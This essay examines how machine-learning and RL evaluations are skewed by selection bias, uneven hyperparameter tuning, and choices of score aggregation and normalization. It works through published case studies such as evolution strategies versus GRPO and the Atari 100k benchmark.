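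The problem is older than modern reinforcement learning. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied supervised classifiers on 13 small data sets. In one protocol, they tuned a classifier's two hyperparameters on all the data, fixed them, and measured the error by repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. In the other, they tuned them again within each training portion, so the test examples never influenced the settings. The first protocol gave a lower error on all 13 sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. The largest difference was on a breast cancer set, where three classifiers tested under a sound protocol were only 0.2 points apart.

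Tuning on noisy scores can produce a worse model as well as an inflated score. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a flexible version that had a separate scaling setting for every input. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart disease dataset, it scored better on the measure used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. The extra settings gave the tuning procedure more ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

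Cawley and Talbot also showed that a lenient tuning protocol can make one method falsely appear better than others. Three classifiers were statistically tied when each was tuned separately on every training set. But when one of them instead reused typical settings from the first five training sets on the remaining ones, a common shortcut at the time, it became significantly better than its rivals. They call this difference "entirely spurious". Using the shortcut for every classifier was still unfair. When they compared its effect on two of them, it favoured the same one significantly on five of the 13 data sets.

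Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give a better idea of how common real damage is. They reanalysed large published records of tuning runs, again mostly for supervised learning. In 38.5% of runs, tuning barely improved the test score at any point, so there was little gain to lose. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice did as well on test data as any configuration that had led earlier in the same search. In about 10% of them, it did worse than the default or the first configuration tried.

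### Seeds, checkpoints, temperatures and test questions

The same calculation applies whenever someone keeps the highest of several scores. Reporting the best of five seeds overstates the result by an expected 1.2s, and averaging the top three of ten still overstates it by 1.1s. Other researchers can't reuse a good seed, because the same seed will give a different score after almost any change to the code or hardware.

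Checkpoints add many more results to choose from. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the effect of choosing the best checkpoint in 75 training runs by splitting the test questions in half at random, 200 times. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so almost all of the gain came from choosing and scoring on the same questions.

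In reinforcement learning, the best checkpoint may be genuinely better, because scores can peak and then collapse, as they did in Lin's programming runs. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which compares ways of branching a model's answers during RLVR, recalculated its results under several rules for choosing which checkpoint to report. Reporting each run's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed training budget raised the baselines' scores by 1.98 points and the new methods' by 1.71. The main leads remained, but several comparisons with margins of less than a point reversed. The paper notes that most RLVR papers don't state which rule they used, which makes their small margins hard to interpret.

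*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs from which the developers shipped the checkpoint with the highest score on a quick 19-test benchmark. Scores fluctuated between nearby checkpoints, falling as low as 14 passes. Picking the top checkpoint is a reasonable bet, particularly as each run had an unbroken stretch of checkpoints with at least 18 passes. But its score is a biased estimate of its quality because the same score was used to select it, and an unbiased estimate would require an independent test.

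Reporting only the best evaluation setting also inflates scores. Even if temperature made no difference, the best of the eleven temperatures in *A Sober Look* would score about 3 points too high, given the standard error of 1.9 points calculated earlier for an average of ten tests.

These choices also multiply the number of candidates. A team that saves ten checkpoints from each of 27 runs and reports the highest score is choosing from 270 candidates. If the candidates were independent, the multiplier would rise from 2.0 to 2.8. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller.

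Retraining with new seeds does not remove the bias that comes from tuning on the test questions. If a team picks its learning rate by the AIME'24 score, the chosen rate may win because it produces behavior that happens to suit those 30 problems, and models retrained at that rate may behave the same way. Hu and Tang show that this effect can be large when there are few questions. They studied GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions from TREC, a question-classification set, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points, but the gain on 600 other questions was 19.2. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA does not change the model's weights, so none of these gaps came from training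 seeds.

### Choose on one set of runs and report another

The remedy is to keep the scores used for choosing apart from the scores used for reporting. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate tuning and test seeds for every method, including the baselines. Adding separate questions gives the following procedure:

1. Before training, list the configurations, the tuning seeds and the tuning questions. Fix the rules for choosing a checkpoint and an evaluation temperature, and decide how many final runs each method will get.
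2. Run the sweep and choose one configuration per method, using only the tuning questions.
3. Train each chosen configuration again from the start with new seeds. Choose checkpoints by the same rule and on the same tuning questions as before.
4. Test the new models on questions that played no part in any choice, and report every new run, including failures.

The winning run from the sweep has to be left out of the final average. In the 27-cell example its score is 4 points too high, so averaging it with four new runs would leave a bias of 0.8 points. If the new runs score poorly, the team also can't test the runner-up setting and report whichever does better, because that would be another selection and would require a third set of seeds.

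Recent papers already follow parts of this procedure. *PragReST* (2026), which uses GRPO to train models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint after every step and picks one by its accuracy on a set that shares no items with the four test benchmarks. *Budget Internalization* (2026), a study of RLVR with limits on answer length, trains each of its six main conditions with three seeds. For every seed, it reports results for both the checkpoint chosen on validation data and the final one at step 300, so readers can see how much the choice of checkpoint matters.

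### Do fresh runs waste compute?

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the two-stage approach as a starting point but notes the objection that the sweep may use most of the compute budget, while the final average ignores all of the sweep's runs. This looks wasteful for language models, where one run can take days on many processors.

Once the sweep has identified a configuration, rerunning it takes few additional runs. A 27-cell grid with one run per cell and five fresh runs of the winner takes 32 runs. The average of those five runs has no selection bias and, if the standard deviation across seeds (s) is 2 points, a standard error of 0.9 points. Running every cell three times takes 81 runs and leaves a bias of up to 2.3 points in the winner's average. The larger sweep does choose better. When the true spread between configurations is also 2 points, its winner is about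 0.6 points better than the winner of the single-run sweep, but the larger sweep takes 54 more runs.

Evidence is mixed on whether repeating each configuration with different seeds helps tuning. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, tuned PPO on two small control tasks and found that repeats during the search did not lead to settings that worked better across seeds. In the experiments by Eimer and colleagues, random search did better with three tuning seeds than with one, but increasing from three to five worsened its results on both tasks.

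Patterson and colleagues report the processor time for two experimental designs. The first ran every configuration three times, which took about 660 hours, and then ran each winner 250 more times, which took another 1,100. Its total of 1,762 hours was less than the 2,208 needed for the second design, which ran every configuration ten times without rerunning the winners. The first design ranked the four algorithms correctly in all 10,000 simulations, while the second got the order wrong on Acrobot 31% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first design chose a single configuration for all six tasks and ranked the algorithms by their average, which is easier to estimate than a ranking on each task.

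Even one fresh run of the winner is useful. In the example with 27 equal configurations, a new run is typically off by 2 points in either direction, while the winning score from the sweep is nearly always too high, typically by about 4 points.

A team can sometimes reuse old scores safely. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that chose a model by its score on a set of questions and now wants to test an update. The old model's score on those questions is probably inflated, which counts against the update, so reusing the score makes a false upgrade less likely. Discarding it can lose up to half of the paired data. By the same logic, a team short of compute could compare fresh runs of its new method with the baseline's best score from a sweep. A win would be more convincing, but a real gain smaller than the inflation in the baseline's score could be missed.

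A more serious objection in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* is that fresh runs give a precise score for the chosen configuration but don't show how uncertain the choice was. A second sweep might pick another configuration with a different true score. The interval around the fresh runs is therefore appropriate for the claim that this configuration scores 50%, but too narrow for a claim about what the method achieves after tuning. Repeating the whole sweep would resolve this, but it would take an enormous amount of compute.

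As an option that needs less compute, the paper suggests running each configuration about ten times, resampling those runs many times, and recording the highest average each time. This shows how much the result depends on which runs are drawn, but it doesn't remove the bias, because each recorded value is still a maximum. Resampling also adds noise, so if the configurations are equally good, the average of these maxima is even further above their true performance than the original winner's score. Choosing the winner on the resampled runs and scoring it on the runs left out of that resample would avoid the bias without any new training.

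## How should methods be compared when they need different amounts of tuning?

Even if seeds had no effect on scores, researchers could rank the same two methods differently by tuning them differently. Suppose one in ten of method A's configurations scores 80% and the rest score 50%, while eight in ten of method B's configurations score 70% and the rest score 50%. A has the higher best score, but someone who tries only a few configurations of each will usually do better with B.

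The most useful comparison depends on how much tuning the reader can do. A laboratory about to spend months on one large model can search thoroughly, so it needs to know the best score each method can reach. A developer who can train only once needs to know which method works best at its default settings. Most research teams can do perhaps ten or twenty runs, and want the method with the best expected result for that *tuning budget*, the number of configurations or runs a method gets before the team reports its result.

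In the example, A can reach the higher score. At default settings, the winner depends on what each method's designers recommend. If A's default is its one good configuration, A wins without any tuning. Finding the winner for a given tuning budget takes a short calculation.

### Performance against tuning budget

If a team tries k configurations at random and keeps the best, its expected result is the average value of the highest of k scores. Researchers can estimate this for many values of k from one finished sweep. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommended reporting this expected score on validation data alongside the test score. Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, corrected inaccuracies in the original equation.

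Sort the sweep's N scores from lowest to highest, y₁ to y_N. If all the scores differ, one drawn at random is no higher than yᵢ with probability i/N, so k independent draws are all no higher than yᵢ with probability (i/N)ᵏ. Subtracting the same quantity for the next score down leaves the chance that yᵢ is the highest of the k. Weighting each score by that chance gives

$$E[\text{best of }k]=\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

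For method A, the probability that all k draws miss the good configuration is 0.9ᵏ, so the expected best score is 80 − 30 × 0.9ᵏ. For method B, the expected best score is 70 − 20 × 0.2ᵏ.

| Configurations tried | Expected best score, method A | Expected best score, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 55.7 | 69.2 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| 20 | 76.4 | 70.0 |
| 50 | 79.8 | 70.0 |

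The two curves cross between 10 and 11 configurations. B is better by nearly 8 points with a budget of 5 configurations, and A is better by nearly 10 with a budget of 50. A paper that gives only the best score from each sweep reports a single point on each curve, so readers can't tell whether the order would hold for their own budget.

The curves are averages, and the result of a single search can be quite different. With five configurations of each method, a search finds A's good configuration 41% of the time, and in those cases A wins by at least 10 points. Plotting the spread around each curve is therefore worthwhile.

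A sweep gives reliable estimates only for budgets well below the number of configurations it tried. The formula allows the same configuration to be drawn more than once, so for a sweep of ten configurations and a budget of ten, it gives a 35% chance of never trying the best one. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues advise collecting many more configurations than the largest budget on the plot. Selection bias also raises the curve of an erratic method more than that of a steady one.

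### Two large tests of optimisers

The most thorough comparisons come from supervised learning, where runs take less compute. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues compared versions of two optimisers, SGD and Adam, on nine tasks that included classifying images and predicting text. SGD uses one step size for all parameters, while Adam adapts the step to each parameter. For each version, they trained models with many random hyperparameter settings, then resampled the results to simulate searches of different sizes.

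On a task picked at random, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to perform best at every tuning budget. The SGD variants scored about 20% worse in relative terms at small budgets and about 10% worse at large ones. On individual tasks, however, the ranking could change with the budget. On a set of film reviews, tuning only Adam's learning rate had about an 80% chance of giving the best result at small budgets, but beyond about 50 configurations, tuning its other three hyperparameters as well was likely to give a better result.

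That crossing helps to resolve an apparent disagreement with Choi and colleagues (2019), who argued that a general optimiser should never do worse than a special case of itself. Adam with four tunable hyperparameters can match Adam with one by leaving the other three at their recommended values, so its best attainable score is at least as high. But a small search covers four hyperparameters only sparsely, and on the classification tasks the four-hyperparameter version did worse on average up to a budget of 16. Adding a hyperparameter can therefore raise the best score a method can reach while lowering the score most teams will get from it.

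In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) tested 15 optimisers on eight problems, using more than 50,000 runs. They gave each optimiser four budgets: one run at default settings, and searches over 25, 50 and 75 configurations. They tuned with one seed, then trained each winning configuration with ten seeds.

Schmidt and colleagues found that no optimiser won on every problem and that the ranking changed with the tuning budget. Searching 50 configurations improved the median result by about 3.4% over the defaults. Trying several optimisers at their default settings and keeping the best did about as well as tuning a single one, so someone who just wants a good model can treat the choice of optimiser as one more setting to search over. They warn that their conclusions may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where default settings could be much less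 reliable.

### How much of the configuration space works?

A full curve contains more detail than most readers need. A simpler measure is the share of configurations that score close to a method's best. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) used this measure in *Beyond Success Rates* for offline goal-reaching, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour how to reach any goal it is given. They tested four algorithms with 64 configurations each and five seeds per configuration. The configurations differed in learning rate and in a temperature that sets how strongly the agent favours the recorded actions that look most useful.

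The table shows success rates on the AntMaze-M maze task and on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. A configuration counts as near-best if its success rate is at least 90% of the highest rate for the same algorithm.

| Algorithm | Maze: best | Maze: average | Maze: near-best share | Cube: best | Cube: average | Cube: near-best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRL | 84% | 66% | 59% | 18% | 7% | 2% |
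| CRL | 83% | 67% | 66% | 28% | 12% | 8% |
| GCIVL | 74% | 49% | 3% | 91% | 70% | 56% |
| GCIQL | 70% | 34% | 3% | 77% | 53% | 28% |

The average column is also the expected result of trying one random configuration. On the maze, QRL leads GCIQL by 14 points when both use their best configuration, but by an average of 32 points when each uses a random one. If a share ρ of configurations is near-best, k random tries find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. For a 90% chance of finding one on the maze, QRL needs 3 tries and GCIQL needs about 73.

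The share is measured relative to each method's own best score, so a high share alone is not enough to recommend a method. On a harder manipulation task called Scene, a quarter of CRL's configurations reached at least 80% of its best success rate, but that best rate was only 19%. Töpperwien and colleagues therefore report the share together with the average and best success rates.

Their figures may also make the algorithms look easier to tune than they are. They divided training into four phases, and after the first, all 64 configurations started each phase from the checkpoint of the previous phase's best configuration. The table covers the last phase, so a bad learning rate could hurt performance for only part of a full run.

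Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure sensitivity across tasks instead. They compare a method's average score using the best configuration for each task with its average score using the best single configuration for all tasks. A large drop means users will have to retune the method for each new problem. Noise inflates this drop, because picking a separate winner for each task creates more opportunities to select a configuration that scored well by chance than picking one winner overall.

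### How the range of a grid can decide the winner

All these measures depend on which configurations the researchers consider. Suppose methods C and D both score 70% at their best learning rate, lose 5 points at ten times or a tenth of that rate, 20 points at a factor of a hundred, and 45 at a factor of a thousand. C works best at 10⁻⁶ and D at 10⁻⁴. A team tries 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for both:

| Learning rate | Method C | Method D |
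|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 65% | 25% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 65% | 65% |

C appears to win by 5 points, although the methods are equally good and had identical grids. D's scores are still rising at the edge of its grid, a sign that the grid may be too narrow. The usual remedy is to extend the grid until the best value has a worse neighbour on each side. Two more runs of D, at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, would give 70% and 65% and remove C's false lead.

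When scores are noisy, a best value at the edge of a grid is weaker evidence that better values lie outside it. In a grid with three values of each of two hyperparameters, eight of the nine cells lie on an edge, so if all nine are equally good, the best score will fall on an edge by chance 89% of the time. Extending a grid also adds tuning runs, so a team that does this only for its own method gives that method extra chances to win. The team should apply the same rule for extending the grid to both its method and the baseline, and count the extra runs in the tuning budget.

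Random search avoids the fixed points of a grid but still needs a range. A range that is too narrow can leave out the best values, and one that is too wide wastes configurations. If training fails in half of one method's range, a budget of ten configurations yields only about five usable ones. Schmidt and colleagues found that the choice of range significantly affects the ranking of optimisers, and they cite Choi and colleagues' suggestion that this choice may matter more than anything else.

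Prabhu Teja S and colleagues propose treating the hyperparameter range as part of the method, so designers would have to publish one along with the update rule. Most designers had not done this, so the researchers estimated the ranges themselves. They searched widely on a standard set of tasks, kept the configurations that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to them. They didn't count this search in the tuning budget because later users can reuse the ranges. But most of their test tasks came from the same set, so a new kind of task might need more tuning than their curves suggest.

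### Evolution strategies and GRPO

A recent dispute about training language models shows how hard it is to judge whether two methods were tuned fairly. Evolution strategies improve a model without computing gradients. At each step, the algorithm makes a group of variants, often 30, by adding random noise to all the model's weights. It scores the variants' answers and moves the weights towards the noise that produced better scores. The main hyperparameters are the noise size and the step size.

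Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO on the number puzzle Countdown. They trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and gave every method the same number of scored answers. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points, PPO by 17.9 and the better of two GRPO versions by 21.4. On Qwen2.5-3B, evolution strategies reached 60.5% accuracy and GRPO 32.5%.

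Qiu and colleagues used one configuration of evolution strategies for all seven models, but tried four configurations per model for PPO and GRPO. They argue that this put their own method at a disadvantage. It did in the number of configurations, but the grid had only two learning rates, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and two strengths for a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With two values per hyperparameter, every value is at an edge of the grid. For GRPO, the higher learning rate worked better on four of the seven models and the weaker penalty on five, so better values could easily lie outside the grid. Earlier trials, which this count leaves out, may also have informed the single configuration for evolution strategies.

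*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) swept three noise sizes for evolution strategies, each with a step half as large. For GRPO, it swept four learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, without the penalty. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training on each of four tasks separately, and the last row gives the paper's estimate of training compute.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
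|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Compute relative to GRPO | – | 1 | 3.7 times | 11 times |

Hoy and colleagues found that with 100 steps, evolution strategies and GRPO were within a point of each other on Countdown. With 300 steps, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. But the 100-step version used about 600,000 scored answers, while GRPO used about 40,000. Qiu and colleagues had reported that evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many scored answers to match reinforcement learning. Hoy and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would match GRPO, so their result does not directly contradict this, but it does not support the claim of greater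 efficiency either.

The sweeps were also slightly uneven. The GRPO sweep included learning rates both below and above the best one, 10⁻⁵. The best noise size for evolution strategies was the largest of the three tested, so a larger one might have done better.

The small gaps in the table are also hard to interpret. Hoy and colleagues trained on Countdown with three seeds as the first stage of a longer experiment. After 100 steps, evolution strategies averaged 74.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and GRPO averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The difference of 5.3 points has a standard error of 2.8, so three runs per method are too few to establish which method scores higher. The untrained model averaged 20.8% in the experiments with evolution strategies and 17.2% in those with GRPO. It was the same model and always chose its most probable output, so something in the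 testing must have differed, which could also have shifted the trained models' scores by a few points.

Most of the models differ between the two studies, but both trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Countdown:

| Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 51.6% after 500 steps | 38.8% and 39.4% |
| Hoy and colleagues, one seed | 37.4% after 100 steps | 37.8% |

GRPO scored nearly the same in both studies, despite the different sweeps. Their results differed for evolution strategies, which Qiu and colleagues trained for five times as many steps as Hoy and colleagues did. On this model, training length therefore seems to explain the difference better than poor tuning of GRPO does, although the studies also used different noise sizes. Poor tuning could still explain part of the 28-point gap on Qwen2.5-3B, since Hoy and colleagues did not train that model.

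The evidence so far suggests that evolution strategies can match GRPO on this puzzle and may beat it after long training. It doesn't show which method is better for a fixed amount of compute. That comparison would require plotting each method's performance against the total compute used for tuning and training.

### Giving the extra tuning to the baseline

When a team can't tune both methods well, it can tune the one it expects to do worse. Chaudhry (2026) did this in *Is It RL or Data?*, which compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples answers from a model, keeps those a program marks correct, and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same prompts, which asked for the result of a series of operations on a range of whole numbers.

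Chaudhry tried nine configurations of rejection sampling on each of three prompt sets, combining three learning rates with three numbers of passes through the data, but only one configuration of GRPO. In the main comparison, which used 73 prompts that the untrained model sometimes solved, GRPO averaged 77.8% on 300 test problems, compared with 66.9% for rejection sampling. GRPO led by 12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points with the three training seeds, and by an average of 8.4 and 9.2 points on the other two prompt sets.

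Trying more configurations of GRPO could only have raised its best attainable score, so the extra tuning for rejection sampling can't explain GRPO's lead. However, Chaudhry took most of the GRPO recipe from an earlier study of GRPO on the same kind of task, so GRPO may have benefited from tuning that someone else had already done.

The sweep's results suggest that the choice of configuration mattered little for rejection sampling, though the sweep was too small to identify the best one reliably. It used one seed and 100 validation problems, so each score had a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the nine scores on the main prompt set ranged only from 58% to 66%. The measure from Adkins and colleagues also suggests that the choice had a small effect. Validation accuracy averaged 66.7% with the best configuration for each prompt set and 65.0% with the best single configuration for all three.

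The best settings on two of the three prompt sets were at an edge of the grid, which is no more often than we would expect by chance in a grid this small. On the main set, the best setting had the lowest learning rate. An even lower rate would change the model less, and the untrained model scored 67.3% on the test, so extending the grid to lower rates is unlikely to close a gap of 11 points.

Total compute was also close to equal on the main prompt set. Training took 24.4 GPU-hours for rejection sampling, including the eight configurations that lost, and 25.1 for GRPO. GRPO sampled more answers on that set, 19,200 against 14,016, but it also led on the two prompt sets where both methods sampled 19,200.

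The sweep covered only the learning rate and the number of passes, and other choices could matter more. Rejection sampling kept every correct answer, so easy prompts dominated its training data. On the prompt set of mixed difficulty, only 595 of 7,961 answers came from hard prompts, although most of GRPO's gain on the test came from hard problems. Rejection sampling also drew all its answers from the untrained model. When Chaudhry instead sampled in three rounds, each time from the latest model, accuracy rose 3.2 points to 70.1% without a new sweep. Chaudhry therefore limits the claim to this recipe for rejection sampling at this budget. Limiting the number of answers per prompt, or sampling from the latest model more often, might bring rejection sampling closer to GRPO.

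## What does an average over benchmarks hide?

Most comparisons use several tasks and combine the scores into one number. How researchers combine them can decide which method wins, even when every score is exact. Suppose two methods have these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Median | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 20 | 20 | 43.3 | 20 | 1 |
| Method B | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40.0 | 30 | 2 |

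A has the higher mean, because its 30-point lead on task 1 outweighs two 10-point deficits. B has the higher median and wins more tasks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies voting theory to benchmarks, calls the usual reliance on averages utilitarian, because only the total matters, however unevenly the gains are spread. Counting wins instead gives each task one vote, but the results can form a cycle. If the rankings of three methods on three tasks are ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two tasks out of three.

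A large gain on one test can decide a ranking based on mean scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train for specially to put a model at the top. If the model trails by Δ points in an average over m datasets, it needs mΔ extra points to catch up, and they can all come from one dataset. In an average of six tests, two more correct answers on a 30-question AIME set make up a 1-point deficit.

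No one has to cheat for this to happen. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, propose C3PO, a version of GRPO that adds learned random noise to the model's weights, so that the answers in a group come from slightly different models. These are the scores for one of their two 7-billion-parameter models:

| Test | GRPO | C3PO | Difference |
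|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.4 | 27.5 | +2.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.1 | 26.3 | +4.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| MATH500 | 84.9 | 84.5 | −0.4 |
| AMC'23 | 69.4 | 70.0 | +0.6 |
| Minerva | 37.0 | 36.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | 43.0 | 44.0 | +1.0 |

Nearly all of C3PO's lead comes from two AIME sets. The average weights every test equally, so each AIME question counts about 17 times as much as a MATH500 question. If every question counted equally, the two models would be tied, with GRPO solving an average of 472.4 of the 630 questions outside Minerva and C3PO solving 472.5. GRPO is slightly ahead on Minerva. Venkatkrishna and colleagues say that the gains are concentrated on harder tests, and a reader who cares most about hard problems may prefer to weight every test equally.

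The small tests also contribute most of the noise. The paper gives each average a standard error of about 0.5 points. But if errors on the six tests are independent, its figures for the separate tests imply a standard error of about 1.0 for each average and 1.5 for the gap between them. The 1-point lead is therefore smaller than the standard error from testing alone.

### How rescaling sets the weight of each task

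Accuracy at least has the same range on every test. Scores in video games don't, so researchers rescale them before averaging. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a widely used collection of Atari games for testing agents, used the formula

$$z=\frac{\text{score}-\text{low reference}}{\text{high reference}-\text{low reference}}$$

In human-normalised scores, the low reference is an agent that acts at random and the high reference is a human player, so 0 means random play and 1 means human level. When two methods are compared, the low reference cancels out, and the gap between their average scores is

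$$\bar z_A-\bar z_B=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{a_m-b_m}{\text{high}_m-\text{low}_m}$$

where a and b are the raw scores on each of M tasks. A task's weight is therefore one divided by the distance between its references. The reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) show how much this distance varies. A human beats random play by 12 points in Boxing and by about 69,500 in Private Eye, so one extra point in Boxing counts as much as about 5,800 in Private Eye.

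In the three-task example, A wins if all three ranges are equal, but B wins if the range on task 1 is more than 1.5 times the range on the other two.

Scaling scores to human performance gives extra weight to games that people find hard and computers find easy. *The Reactor* (2017) found that ten high-scoring games typically explained more than half of the variance between algorithms on a set of 57 games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), two of the agents examined had normalized scores above 50 on James Bond, meaning more than 50 times the human margin over random play. That one result adds at least 0.9 to a mean over 55 games, almost as much as human-level play on every game would. The median avoids this problem but ignores too much, since an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing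 it.

Some papers use a baseline method as the reference instead. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, many papers divided scores by PPO's. A small gain then looks very large in games where PPO scores close to zero, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games dominated the resulting mean. They recommend normalizing scores with estimates of each game's lowest and highest possible scores.

A third choice is to use the worst and best methods in the comparison as references. With only A and B, the winner on each task scores 1 and the loser scores 0, so B leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding method C, which scores 50, 80 and 80, changes the ranges. B's average falls to 0.19 while A's stays at 0.33, so A is now ahead, although neither method's raw scores have changed.

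*Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar effect in real data. It compares eight older algorithms on 14 small tasks and rescales the scores in two ways. One divides a method's score by another method's average, and the other uses the share of runs in which one method beats another. Q-Parl2 came second by share of wins but last by ratio, while AC-Scaled rose from fifth to first.

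### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much the usual summary could vary by chance. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent learns each of 26 games from 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most papers had used three or five runs per game and reported the median of the 26 average scores. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms, and a second version of one of them, 100 times each on every game. These 15,600 runs, plus 2,600 more to check the intervals, took 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days.

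They then drew small sets of runs from this collection to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied so much that some published ones were far too high or too low. The published medians ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but DER may well be better. SPR was the newest of the five algorithms, and with five runs per game, the 95% interval for its lead over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18 on the human-normalised scale. Reasonably precise medians required 50 to 100 runs. Even when they compared SPR with itself, using 100 runs on each side, the two medians could differ by 20%.

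The median was also biased with few runs. Noise in the average scores can change which games are in the middle, and the resulting error doesn't cancel out over many repetitions. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, more than a third of its average lead over the corrected version of DrQ.

Some comparisons also used different scoring rules. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. Another paper picked the best of eight configurations separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this for DER with a hyperparameter that had no effect, and selection bias alone accounted for much of the paper's claimed improvement over DER.

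### Four tools for reporting many tasks

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, which pools the rescaled scores from all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs each, it drops 65 scores at each end and averages the remaining 130. Because it uses so many scores, it varies much less than the median. For SPR, the expected interquartile mean differed by 0.006 between three runs and 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for the median.

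A *performance profile* shows the whole distribution. For each threshold, it gives the share of runs that score above it, averaged over tasks. In the three-task example:

| Threshold | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33% | 100% |
| 50 | 33% | 33% |
| 70 | 33% | 0% |

These figures show that B is the safer choice and that only A scores above 60. The area under a profile is the mean (if no score is negative), and the profile crosses 50% at the median. If one method's profile is never below the other's, neither the mean, the median nor the interquartile mean can rank that method lower. If the profiles cross, these measures may disagree, and readers have to decide which scores matter to them. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human margin but fewer above most lower thresholds.

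The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. Researchers compare every run of the first method with every run of the second, count a tie as half a win, and average the results over tasks. Many claimed improvements on Procgen had a probability of only 50–70%, and the claimed improvement of UCB-DrAC over PLR had 40–50%. The measure ignores the size of the gain, so a method that is 1% better on every run gets the same 100% as one that is twice as good.

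The last tool, the *stratified bootstrap*, puts an interval around any of these measures. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, but resamples each task's runs separately and recalculates the measure over all tasks each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### When a failed run disappears

Suppose eight runs of a method score 0, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80 and 82. Their mean is 66.5. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, which gives 75. A second method that always scores 73 ranks higher by the mean but lower by the interquartile mean. If the run that scored 70 had scored 0 instead, the first method's interquartile mean would still be 75. If the run that scored 72 had also scored 0, it would fall to 57.

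Which measure is better depends on how much a failed run would matter to the user. Someone who can recognise a failed run and repeat it will do better with the first method, because its seven successful runs average 76 and getting one takes only about 1.14 (8/7) attempts on average. For someone who can do only one long run, or who can't tell that it has failed, a one-in-eight chance of scoring 0 could easily outweigh a few extra points.

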